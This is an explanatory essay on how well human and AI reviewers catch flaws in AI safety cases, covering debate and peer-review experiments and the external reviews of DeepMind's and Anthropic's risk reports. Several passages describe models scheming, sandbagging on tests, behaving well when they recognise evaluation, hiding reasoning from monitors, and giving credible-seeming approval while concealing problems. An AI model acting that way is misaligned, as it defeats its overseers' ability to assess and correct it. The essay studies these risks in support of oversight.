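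In the main experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes checking it online. Half of them also got a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research. The freelancers with the list got 73% right, compared with 74% for those without it.

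In both groups, people became more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. When they found nothing against the answer, many took that as evidence for it. One participant, who couldn't work out a legal question, wrote that there was "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Experts thought only 39% of the guiding questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a helpful direction. A reviewer who followed a poor list of objections could finish it, find nothing, and trust the safety case more than before.

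Recchia and colleagues know of no published test in which any such method helped human judges do better than they would with a leading AI model that simply gives its best answer. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) also argues that earlier debate experiments made the wrong comparison. Debate's ten-point advantage is therefore over a rather bad adviser. That comparison may still be right for a safety case whose author has a strong reason to mislead, but most developers are presumably right more often than chance.

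### The right verdict for the wrong reason

A judge who guesses between two answers will be right half the time. If 15% of the judges in Carro and colleagues' debates had found a decisive reason and the other 85% had guessed, 57.5% would have been right, almost exactly the share in the table. The same share could result from many judges understanding a little, so accuracy alone can't show which happened.

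This matters in a safety review because the developer will fix only what the reviewer objected to. If a reviewer correctly rejects the case for the coding assistant, but only because 40 exercises are too few, the developer can run 400 with the same broken scoring script, and the reviewer will have no objection left.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) built *FindTheFlaws*, a set of tests that separates judging whether a solution is correct from identifying what is wrong with it. It contains long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, some correct and some flawed. Most of the flawed ones come with an expert's explanation of the error. The tests are mainly for AI models, but human experts took some of them too. The table shows how often each named the actual error in a flawed solution.

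| Flawed text | Human experts | Best AI model |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written answer to a medical question | 34% | 80% |
| Argument about whether a program is correct | 60% | 77% |
| Argument that reaches the right verdict on a program for the wrong reason | 26% | 40% |

The medical figure comes from a single clinician, and the questions were chosen because they were hard for AI models. An AI model also decided whether two descriptions of an error matched, so the percentages are approximate. The programmers scored 0.89 on a standard scale from 0 to 1 at judging whether an argument about a program was right, but they could explain what was wrong with a flawed argument only 60% of the time.

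The last row suggests a risk in appointing an opponent, who may correctly call a safety case flawed but give a bad reason. Judging from the programmers' results, a reviewer who agrees with the conclusion will usually fail to see what is wrong with the reason. But the experts often disagreed with one another on this task, so some of the apparent failures may only be different descriptions of the same error.

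Debate experiments could use tests like these to check whether a side won by pointing out the real flaw. A safety review can't do that, because nobody has a list of the true flaws, but it can require reviewers to write down the exact step they reject and what would change their minds. The developer's reply would then show whether the objection was good.

### What can be taught

All these experiments with people tested the effect of assigning roles. None of them compared trained attackers or judges with untrained ones. There is therefore some evidence for appointing an opponent, but almost none for training that opponent first.

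The best evidence that attacking an argument can be taught comes from AI models. Carro and colleagues cite work in which training models to debate made judges more accurate, and other work in which debaters also learned to exploit the judge. They cite an experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues in which making both debaters more persuasive helped judges find the truth. But the longer version of *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an experiment in which judges with a single adviser agreed more, and were less accurate, when the adviser was stronger. Training in persuasion therefore seems safer when both sides get it.

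An opponent's knowledge of the subject probably matters more than their debating skill. Another 2026 experiment that Carro and colleagues cite found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Even an expert opponent can't help when nobody can locate the flaw, as in Barnes and Christiano's physics debates.

A course for judges should do more than teach the names of biases, since knowing the name did not help the judges in the detective study. Some of their written reasons suggest that judges also need practice, on many different cases, at working out which piece of evidence would settle the particular question. In a story about a stolen necklace, 85% of those who relied on physical evidence, such as heel marks, found the culprit, compared with 25% of those who relied on other things. But in a story about a missing quarterback,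 people who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest (63% compared with 76%), so "look at the physical evidence" is a poor general rule.

Such practice would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could have half of a group of judges practice on 20 debates, telling them after each one who was right and which objection was decisive, and then compare the two halves on the same new debates.

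## Do AI assistants help human reviewers find errors?

Even after training, reviewers in the *BMJ* trial missed about two-thirds of the planted errors. An organisation could instead give its reviewers an AI assistant that reads the same document and lists possible problems. These assistants now find many errors that people miss. It is less clear whether a person with an assistant does better than a person alone, because people often accept the assistant's mistakes.

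### What each kind of reviewer finds

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, compared human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They took the journals' original human reviews and had three AI models review the same early drafts. The models could open supplementary files and computer code and search the web, and each could make up to five criticisms per paper. Forty-five scientists from matching fields spent 469 hours judging whether each of 2,960 criticisms was correct, how much it mattered, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

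| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, important and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-rated human reviewer of each paper | 92% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |
| Lowest-rated human reviewer of each paper | 79% | 36% |

The best human reviewers made fewer mistakes than the models, but more of their correct criticisms were minor. The limit of five criticisms may have made the models look better, because a reviewer who can make only five will choose the strongest, and the human reviewers made about nine each. But in a later test with AI judges, GPT-5.4 could make up to 15 criticisms and about 95% of them were still good. Some of the criticisms rated incorrect may also be matters of opinion, since two scientists rating the same criticism disagreed about its correctness 14% of the time.

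Of the models' criticisms, 26% were ones that no human reviewer had made, and about 82% of those were correct. The three models together made only 46% of the human reviewers' criticisms. They usually commented on the same parts of a paper as the human reviewers, but often made different criticisms.

One model repeated 27% of a human review, and a second human reviewer repeated 26%, so adding one model to a panel is a bit like adding a person. Adding a second and third model helps less, because models repeat each other more than people do. When Kim and colleagues paired criticisms of the same paper by two different models, 21% of the pairs matched, compared with 3% for two people.

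The scientists praised the models for doing tedious work such as reading a paper's computer code, which one admitted to not doing regularly because it takes too long. This could be very useful in a safety review, where an assistant that read the scoring script for the 40 break-in exercises might find the fault that no one could discover from the written case.

The models' most common weakness was poor knowledge of a field's norms. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for giving too little detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis, although physicists at the laboratory it came from do not expect this. Models also reported as missing information that was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a paper on air pollution for not correcting a known bias, although the paper described the correction in detail.

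### Planted errors

Kim and colleagues had no list of each paper's true flaws, so they could not count the flaws everybody missed. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors, ranging from subtle to blatant, in 30 recent papers, half on astrophysics and half on machine learning. Some errors misreported what a cited paper had found. Others were wrong numbers, mathematical mistakes or general problems, such as an abstract that contradicts the rest of the paper.

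Twelve AI systems reviewed the papers, including the researchers' own, Skepthical, which combines models from three companies and must run calculations and read the cited papers. The table shows the share of errors that some of the systems found. "Short" means a one-sentence request for a referee report, and "long" means 978 lines of instructions on what to check and how.

| System | Instructions | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
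|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | Its own | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Long | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | Short | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| Claude Code | Long | 61.0% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code | Short | 28.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Long | 37.3% | 51.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Short | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| PaperAudit-Bench | Its own | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| OpenReviewer-8B | Its own | 1.1% | 1.7% |

The last two are small models that their developers trained specially for reviewing. This training evidently taught them to write like reviewers without teaching them to find errors, since they found almost none, even in machine learning, the field they were trained on.

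Instructions mattered a great deal for some systems. Claude Code, an AI agent that can run programs, had the same model and tools in both tests. It only read each astrophysics paper and replied when given the short request, but with the long instructions it also wrote and ran 21 scripts to check the papers' numbers and mathematics. It never looked up a cited paper, although it could have, and it found only 27% of the citation errors in astrophysics. Skepthical, which has to look up cited papers, found 47%. A safety team should therefore require its assistant to make each important check and confirm that it did.

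For most systems, fewer than 10% of flags were false on copies of the papers without planted errors. Flags about mathematics were much less reliable, with 30% false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. AI models did nearly all the judging, and Skepthical's own mathematics checker judged the mathematical flags, which may have favoured Skepthical. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), human checkers rejected 17% of the 316 flags that another AI system had raised on published AI papers. That system found 60% of 90 planted mistakes.

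These percentages are the share of flags that were wrong. They can't be combined with the detection rates to calculate d′, which requires the share of sound passages that a system wrongly flagged.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 and the worst caught 30, but together the systems caught 93. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) also reports a gain from pooling, from 71.6% for the best single model to 83.3% for several combined. Combining models may therefore be worthwhile even if they find the same errors more often than people do. However, pooling also combines every system's false alarms, which Litvak did not measure.

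The seven errors that all of Litvak's systems missed were omissions, made by deleting information from a paper. This is worrying for safety reviews, because an omission can be the most serious flaw in a safety case. For example, the coding assistant's developer never mentioned that the assistant might write insecure code for its customers.

### Why earlier AI reviewers missed bad reasoning

AI reviewers looked much worse in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2025). Dycke and Gurevych used AI to make faulty versions of 133 published papers on AI and language processing. The faulty versions presented a correlation as a cause, dropped an important condition from a claim, reported a result that no experiment supported, or made a key result too weak to support the conclusion. For comparison, Dycke and Gurevych also made harmless changes,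 such as switching between American and British spelling.

A good reviewer should be harsher on versions with faults than on versions with harmless changes. But none of the 12 AI systems tested reacted significantly more to the faults, whether measured by scores, the share of positive comments, or the number of comments about the soundness of the research.

This result differs from Zubeldia and colleagues' partly because the studies tested different models. Dycke and Gurevych used GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and other models that were old or small by the standards of 2026. The choice of model matters a lot, since the three leading models in the newer study differed by about 50 percentage points when given the same short request. Most of the older systems also got only a general request for a review or a conference's guidelines, while the newer study's long instructions told models what to check.

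The two studies also measured different things. Zubeldia and colleagues counted an error as found if the review identified it. Dycke and Gurevych looked for a change in the review as a whole, so they might have missed a system that mentioned the fault in one review out of ten. They did show that their method could detect an imaginary reviewer who always named the fault and lowered the score.

Bad reasoning is probably harder to find than a wrong number, because a reviewer can check a sum by itself but has to compare a conclusion with results reported elsewhere in the paper. In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) tested newer systems on Dycke and Gurevych's logical errors. Their own system's reviews named 27% of the errors, and those of the best other system named 21%. Both figures are far below the best results on Zubeldia and colleagues' errors.

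But ProReviewer uses a small model, so a larger one might do better. The best systems in Zubeldia and colleagues' study found 82% to 84% of the general problems, some of which resemble Dycke and Gurevych's faults. Better models and instructions therefore probably explain much of the gap. Testing the leading models with long instructions on Dycke and Gurevych's papers would show how much of the gap is due to the type of error.

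### People and assistants together

An assistant that can find errors on its own does not necessarily improve a person's work. In one experiment, researchers randomly assigned 288 social scientists to 103 teams, which tried to reproduce published results and find errors in the original code. Some teams worked without AI, some worked with ChatGPT, and some let ChatGPT lead. *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* reports that teams without AI found an average of 0.7 more major errors than AI-assisted teams and 1.1 more than AI-led teams. The human-only and AI-assisted teams reproduced results about equally often (94% and 91%), while the AI-led teams did so only 37% of the time. That version of ChatGPT was much weaker than the agents of late 2026, so AI-led teams would probably do far better today. The assisted teams' failure to find as many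 major errors as the human-only teams is harder to dismiss, because they could have ignored ChatGPT.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found that an AI assistant helped reviewers. Default judgments are court rulings against people who did not respond to a lawsuit, in this case over a debt. Reviewers checked whether the documents met a list of legal requirements, such as having the debtor's correct address. With an assistant that cited the documents, their accuracy rose by 6.0% and they spent over 25% less time on each requirement. On three of the requirements, they made 47% to 62% fewer errors.

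The results may differ because the tasks did. The legal reviewers had specific questions and could quickly compare the assistant's answer with the passage it cited. The social scientists had to search code for errors of any kind. Safety reviewers have to do both, so an assistant may help them check particular claims but not find flaws that nobody thought to ask about.

### Accepting the assistant's mistakes

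Psychologists call the acceptance of an assistant's wrong verdict over-reliance or automation bias. A review of AI in medicine, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they thought came from a new AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which encouraged the radiologists to trust the system. A safety team could also come to trust an assistant that does well on its first few cases, and then accept its errors.

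Presenting an AI system's advice better does not necessarily help people find errors in it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested several ways of presenting advice from a system that was right 75% of the time. With one interface, people rejected 44% of the wrong advice and 32% of the correct advice. With another, they rejected 35% and 23%. The interface changed how much people trusted the system, but hardly changed how well they could tell good advice from bad (d′ was only about 0.3 with the first and 0.4 with the second).

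Explanations can even make over-reliance worse. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked facts with an AI assistant. When the assistant was wrong, people who saw its verdict, evidence and reasoning did worse than people without help. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a persuasive explanation could lead people to always defer to the assistant, which would remove the benefit of having a person involved. People also defer more when an answer is hard to check, according to another medical review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, and many claims in a safety case are very hard to check.

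Professional experience seems to help, though not enough. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people judged tutoring decisions. When the AI system gave a wrong label, trained tutors were wrong 66% of the time and members of the public were wrong 75.5% of the time. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a much stronger benefit of medical training among radiology residents, but it included only 20 of them. More senior people may also differ from their juniors in ways that a course can't teach.

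Short courses about AI seem less promising. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) describes a lesson in AI literacy that had no significant effect on the accuracy of people's final decisions. People gave the assistant their own answers first, and it repeated some of their mistakes in its advice. Scepticism about AI might not solve this problem. A safety reviewer who tells an assistant that a case looks sound may get the same opinion back and mistake it for independent support.

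In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people learned about language models by role-playing one in training. They then rated their own AI literacy more than half a standard deviation higher than a comparison group rated its own. But people can know more about AI and still accept its wrong answers, just as people who could name biases still showed them.

A safer approach is to use the assistant only to raise objections, never to clear a document. Checking a false objection wastes some of the reviewer's time, but the reviewer may stop looking if the assistant finds nothing. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls this an omission error, in which a professional fails to act because the AI system did not prompt them to.

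Suppose an assistant finds 70% of the errors and a reviewer finds 24%, as untrained *BMJ* reviewers did. If they search independently, they will find about 77% between them. If the reviewer reads only what the assistant flagged, they will find less than 70%, because the reviewer will wrongly dismiss some real errors. Reviewers should therefore write down their own objections before they see the assistant's. This also prevents the assistant from copying the reviewers' mistakes.

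### When the assistant belongs to the same family

AI developers may use one of their own models to review a safety case about that model or a close relative. In August 2026, Anthropic published a Risk Report that rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour by its Claude models as low. The report includes a review by one of those models, Claude Mythos 5. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic gave Claude access to internal messages, documents and code for the review, which took 24 minutes. Anthropic asked Claude whether the draft misrepresented, left out or redacted too much of what the company knew.

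Claude first disclosed its conflict of interest. It called the assessment candid and largely faithful, but objected that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". That section relied on a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training. The mechanism had failed repeatedly, and some of Anthropic's tests had leaked into the training data. If a model has already seen a test, its good behaviour on it is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

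Claude also objected that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents for judging whether its models are aligned. Claude thought the company could have published a less detailed account. It also disclosed that senior staff had disagreed about raising the risk rating. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if there had been more time. It published the report anyway and included Claude's review.

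These objections are useful, and an outsider without access to the internal record could not have made most of them. They deserve more trust than Claude's praise because Anthropic's staff can check a specific objection against the documents, while the statement that an assessment is "largely faithful" is hard for anyone to check. A misaligned Claude might make the same statement, and might add a few modest criticisms to seem credible. A reader who trusts Claude's approval must therefore already believe much of what the report is meant to show.

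Even an honest Claude could share blind spots with the models it is assessing. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), Anthropic also uses Claude models to monitor how other Claude models behave inside the company, and its staff review only about 50 of the resulting records by hand each week. If Claude models tend to overlook some kind of bad behaviour, the monitors may miss it, and a Claude reviewer may then find their evidence convincing.

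A model from another company would have less of a conflict of interest, though Kim and colleagues' results suggest that it might still miss some of the same flaws. Anthropic could also plant omissions and overstatements in a draft and count how many Claude finds. This would measure whether Claude can find flaws, but not whether it would report one that it had a reason to hide, especially if it recognised the test.

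## What have reviewers of real safety cases caught and missed?

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot air pipe. BAE Systems had recently written a safety case for the Nimrod, which should have identified this sort of danger. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led an official review, published in 2009, and concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident.

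The flaws were easy to spot, since BAE Systems had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". Many of the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had been flying for 30 years. According to Haddon-Cave, the Ministry of Defence's independent adviser, QinetiQ, supported the safety case without having read BAE Systems' reports. Training reviewers in logic or statistics doesn't help if they don't read the documents.

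Haddon-Cave knew there had been a fire and could work backwards from it. Most reviewers have no accident to start from. Greenwell and colleagues, who also had none, found bad reasoning in all three published safety cases they read, but nobody can say whether any of it hid a real danger.

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson advises reviewers to try to show that the system is unsafe. This is meant to counter the confirmation bias of the people who wrote the safety case, as a devil's advocate is supposed to do in a group. The advice is easy to teach, but no published controlled experiment appears to have tested whether this or any other training makes people better at reviewing safety cases. The available evidence is a handful of reviews in which the reviewers explained what they did and what they found, and some of the most detailed are about AI.

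### The case that Gemini could not scheme

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. The argument about its model Gemini 2.5 Pro ran roughly as follows:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs two abilities. It has to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans, and it has to understand its own situation well enough to act on it.
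2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, because it did badly on tests of them.
3. Therefore, Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned.

The conclusion of Google DeepMind's scheming inability safety case follows if its premises are true. Six outsiders each spent about one day a week for three months reviewing the case, or four person-months in total, and reported on it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Between them they knew about safety engineering, machine learning, AI testing and governance, but some had never worked on a safety case before. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft at the end, but the reviewers otherwise worked largely on their own.

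They worked in this order, with some of the later steps running side by side:

1. They studied how safety cases work, including a framework called Assurance 2.0 for building and examining them.
2. Each of them read the case alone and wrote down doubts.
3. They checked what the case covered and which decision it was supposed to support.
4. Two of them checked the logic of every step. Each took one branch of the argument, and then they criticised each other's work.
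5. They worked out for themselves how a model inside Google could cause severe harm, to see whether Google DeepMind had overlooked anything.
6. They weighed the test results by asking whether each would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false.
7. They wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case fails.

### What they objected to

The reviewers first had trouble working out what the safety case claimed. Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. The case was about "internal deployment", but it was unclear whether this meant within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and controls Search and Android. A model that is harmless in a research group could do far more damage with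 access to those products.

The first premise also had little support. Google DeepMind reasoned that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. It described its evidence as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing models with employees, with no worked examples or formal threat modelling.

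They then looked for counterexamples. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. A single bad change, which nobody had hidden, got through the company's ordinary checks and was enough to cause the crashes.

The CrowdStrike outage was an accident, but if a careless employee can cause this much damage by mistake, a saboteur in the same position might need very little stealth to cause it on purpose. The example therefore seriously weakens the premise as a general rule. It doesn't show that Google's own checks would fail in the same way, because CrowdStrike was a different company with different checks.

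The reviewers' second example is weaker. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. That loss is less than half of the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm.

The reviewers needed no special training in logic to find the example of the CrowdStrike outage, which newspapers worldwide had reported. They had to write down the rule behind the argument, as mathematicians do when they look for a warrant, and then ask what sort of event would be a counterexample.

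The second premise depended on the tests. The reviewers judged that the results moderately supported the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on the tasks Google DeepMind had designed. The results only weakly supported the claim that the model lacked these abilities in real use, partly because Google DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model does badly on a test on purpose. The two people who weighed the evidence found that the exercise helped them think, but its results were "not directly useful". They published verdicts such as "weak" and "moderate" rather than numbers, because the numbers would have been very subjective.

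The three counter-cases gathered the larger objections:

- **The tests cannot carry the conclusion.** They show how the model behaves on a narrow set of tasks, while the claim is about abilities it does not have. The model in use may also have tools and stored information that the tested one lacked.
- **Human oversight may not work.** A model can act faster than an employee and on a much larger scale, and many copies of it can make the same mistake at once. The people overseeing it can get tired or come to trust it too much.
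- **Testing the product is not enough.** Regulators in aviation, medicine and nuclear power also expect evidence about the organisation that made the product and how it works.

The last objection is that this type of evidence is insufficient for a decision of this importance, not that a premise is false. It would apply to almost any AI developer, and the reviewers themselves say the gaps reflect the state of the field and are not specific to Google DeepMind. Assurance 2.0 aims for a case that leaves no credible doubt that could change the conclusion, and reviewers who insist on that would probably reject every AI safety case written so far. That may be the right threshold for a very dangerous system, but rejecting every case does not show that a reviewer can tell a good one from a bad one.

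Some of the other findings concern form. The reviewers counted an "or" in the argument as a breach of the framework's rules, but it is logically valid to argue that a model lacks one of two abilities it would need. They also judged the case by the standard for a decision to release a system, although they could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used it for such a decision or meant it as research.

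### Did the method find the flaws?

After the first reading, the reviewers combined their separate lists of concerns and found early versions of much of what they later worked out in detail. Everyone could see that the case was incomplete, and members with more experience of AI, AI testing and safety engineering identified more concerns at this stage. The reviewers think that if Google DeepMind had been answering them quickly, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information before doing any more work.

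This suggests that experience matters a lot and that a careful first reading is worth the effort. The evidence is weak, though, because there were only six people and the experienced ones may have differed from the others in many other ways. The team had also trained for the first reading by spending the previous week studying the methods.

The structured work gave the objections evidence and detail, but when the reviewers went back to their first lists at the end, they found several significant points that nobody had followed up. One was that the case addressed whether the model could scheme but not whether it would. Another was that the argument treated the ability as all or nothing, when a model might have some of it. A third was that a model doesn't need stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively.

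The reviewers conclude that Assurance 2.0 enabled them to find important problems. But they had no comparison group, such as six similar people who spent the same amount of time on the same document without the framework. Robin Bloomfield, who co-wrote the paper, also helped to create Assurance 2.0. The problems may be real even if the framework didn't help the reviewers find them, but the review can't show that other teams should adopt the framework.

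Their advice for new reviewers is more promising. An expert could have a team review a small safety case that another team has already reviewed, and then compare the results. New reviewers would get feedback on a realistic document, which most of the short courses in earlier experiments did not provide. An organisation could also run an experiment that nobody seems to have tried, by giving this exercise to half of its new reviewers and then having everyone review the same unfamiliar case.

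### METR and Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has reviewed a series of reports in which Anthropic argues that the risk of catastrophe from its Claude models is low or very low. For most of these reviews, METR had unpublished evidence and answers from the developer's staff, which Google DeepMind's reviewers lacked.

| METR's review | Anthropic's conclusion | METR's view of the conclusion | Main objection |
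|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Very low risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Agreed | The models might have bad motives that don't appear in their written reasoning |
| March 2026 | Very low risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Agreed | The model might behave well because it recognises tests |
| May 2026 | Very low risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research | Agreed | The evidence was inadequate |
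| October 2026 | Low risk from misaligned behaviour by the models of July 2026 | Agreed | Problems with the methodology |
| November 2026 | Low risk from the same models automating research | Agreed | They may already have crossed an early-warning threshold |

The first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), considered whether a model might, for instance, secretly spoil safety research or copy itself outside the company. Much of its argument relied on the claims that Opus 4 often fails at long and complex tasks, can't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and is unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

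In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with the first claim and mostly agreed with the others. Its main objection was to the second claim. METR argued that a model might need to write out its reasoning to plan a complicated sabotage, but not to act on a simple bad motive, so a lack of suspicious reasoning is weaker evidence than Anthropic thought.

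METR also caught evidence that had little to do with the claim it was supposed to support. Anthropic had cited how easily people can trick Opus 4 into ignoring its instructions as a sign that the model could not carry out complex plans. METR replied that this was almost no evidence of how well the model handles complex tasks.

Anthropic revised the report in response. METR had listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues in an earlier version of its review, and the published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones. Since some of the remaining issues were new, Anthropic must have dealt with more than 11 of the old ones. Revising a safety case until reviewers stop objecting can make its flaws harder to see without fixing them. That danger was smaller here because METR could check some of the answers. For example, it asked how Anthropic had tested its monitoring systems and whether any employee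 had blown the whistle about the report.

METR's March review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), covered a newer model, Opus 4.6. METR worried that the model had behaved well in Anthropic's tests because it could tell they were tests. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, which made it suspect there was more. It agreed that the risk was very low, but said it was confident partly because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

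### The survey of 16 employees

METR's most critical review was about the danger that AI systems will take over research and speed it up so much that nobody can keep it safe. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research, and that the risk from automated research in any field was therefore very low. Most of Anthropic's tests of this ability were no longer informative because its models had become too good at them, so it relied mainly on a survey of its own staff. The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

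METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the survey's faults:

- Only 16 people answered it.
- The lowest answer on offer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 45% had to tick the same box as one who thought it was zero.
- The survey opened by telling people that it was one of the main inputs to a decision about the model's risk level. The table with the most important question asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.
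- Five people did not choose "Unlikely" at first. Anthropic contacted these five to clarify their answers, but did not do the same with people whose answers were reassuring.
- One of the five never gave a direct answer to the question. Anthropic still wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

Anthropic said that some of the five had in mind a different or easier threshold, and that others had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign that anyone had put strong pressure on them, though it had read only summaries of the conversations. Even if everyone was honest, the procedure is a problem, because a company that questions only the alarming answers will correct misunderstandings in those answers but not in the reassuring ones.

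METR also doubted that employees could answer such a question accurately. Its earlier trials had shown how badly people judge the effect of AI on their work.

Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument. AI systems could speed up research enormously without fully automating it, for example by writing all the code, running all the experiments and analysing all the results while people still decide what to study. METR marked itself "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that ruling out full automation was enough to call the risk low. It also wanted an argument for the assumption that AI research would be automated before other dangerous kinds of research.

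Spotting the survey's faults required knowledge of research methods much more than formal logic. Lehman and colleagues found that psychology students got better at this kind of reasoning during two years of graduate study, so people can probably learn it, though not quickly.

METR agreed that the risk was very low but concluded that the evidence in the report was inadequate. These judgments are consistent because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. METR had its own tests of Opus 4.6, and months after the model's release there were no credible reports of it automating an important field of research.

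This outside evidence persuaded METR, but Anthropic could not have used most of it when deciding whether to release the model, because a record of safe use accumulates only after release. Such a record can also mislead, as when people took the Nimrod's 30 years of flying as proof that the aircraft was safe. METR used the record more carefully, as one piece of evidence among several and for a model whose abilities it had tested itself. A regulator who needs an answer before release still has to judge the developer's argument without that record.

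METR's grading system makes the problem harder to see, because a reader who looks only at the grades could easily think the argument was sounder than it was. METR calls a flaw "critical" only if the flaw makes it significantly disagree with the conclusion. Because METR already had outside evidence for the conclusion, it graded even serious faults in Anthropic's main evidence as only "significant". METR acknowledges that without the outside evidence it would have asked for much more information, and would have called some issues critical if the answers had not satisfied it.

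Anthropic agreed to correct the statement about the missing answer, and METR removed one significant and one minor issue from an updated version of its review. The survey's other faults were harder to fix, because Anthropic could not change the questions after people had answered them. METR recommended that Anthropic survey more people next time, use neutral wording and offer an option such as "less than 1%". By the time METR finished its review, Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

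### A threshold near two

Anthropic's next report, in August 2026, was 186 pages long. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its risk rating for misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" and kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence than before.

The argument about misalignment starts from the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine Anthropic's oversight without getting caught. If that is true, Anthropic can treat the lack of any sign of severe misalignment as evidence that there is none. The reasoning is that if there were a problem, we would have seen it, and we have not seen it, so there is no problem. This is the same form as the card argument that mathematics pupils wrongly learned to distrust. The form is valid, so the argument depends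 on whether Anthropic would have seen a problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as its first limitation that the models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes.

METR's staff could not check this premise themselves. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says they questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. Claude Mythos 5's most specific objection to the same assessment was that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had repeatedly failed. It based this objection on internal records that these reviewers had not seen.

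For the section on automated research, METR had much better access. Between August and the end of October, Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal measurements from training, and time with researchers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which is roughly a doubling of the pace of progress.

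The public and private versions of Anthropic's report differed in tone. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic also gave a central estimate slightly below two and thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but added that exceeding two "seems plausible". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

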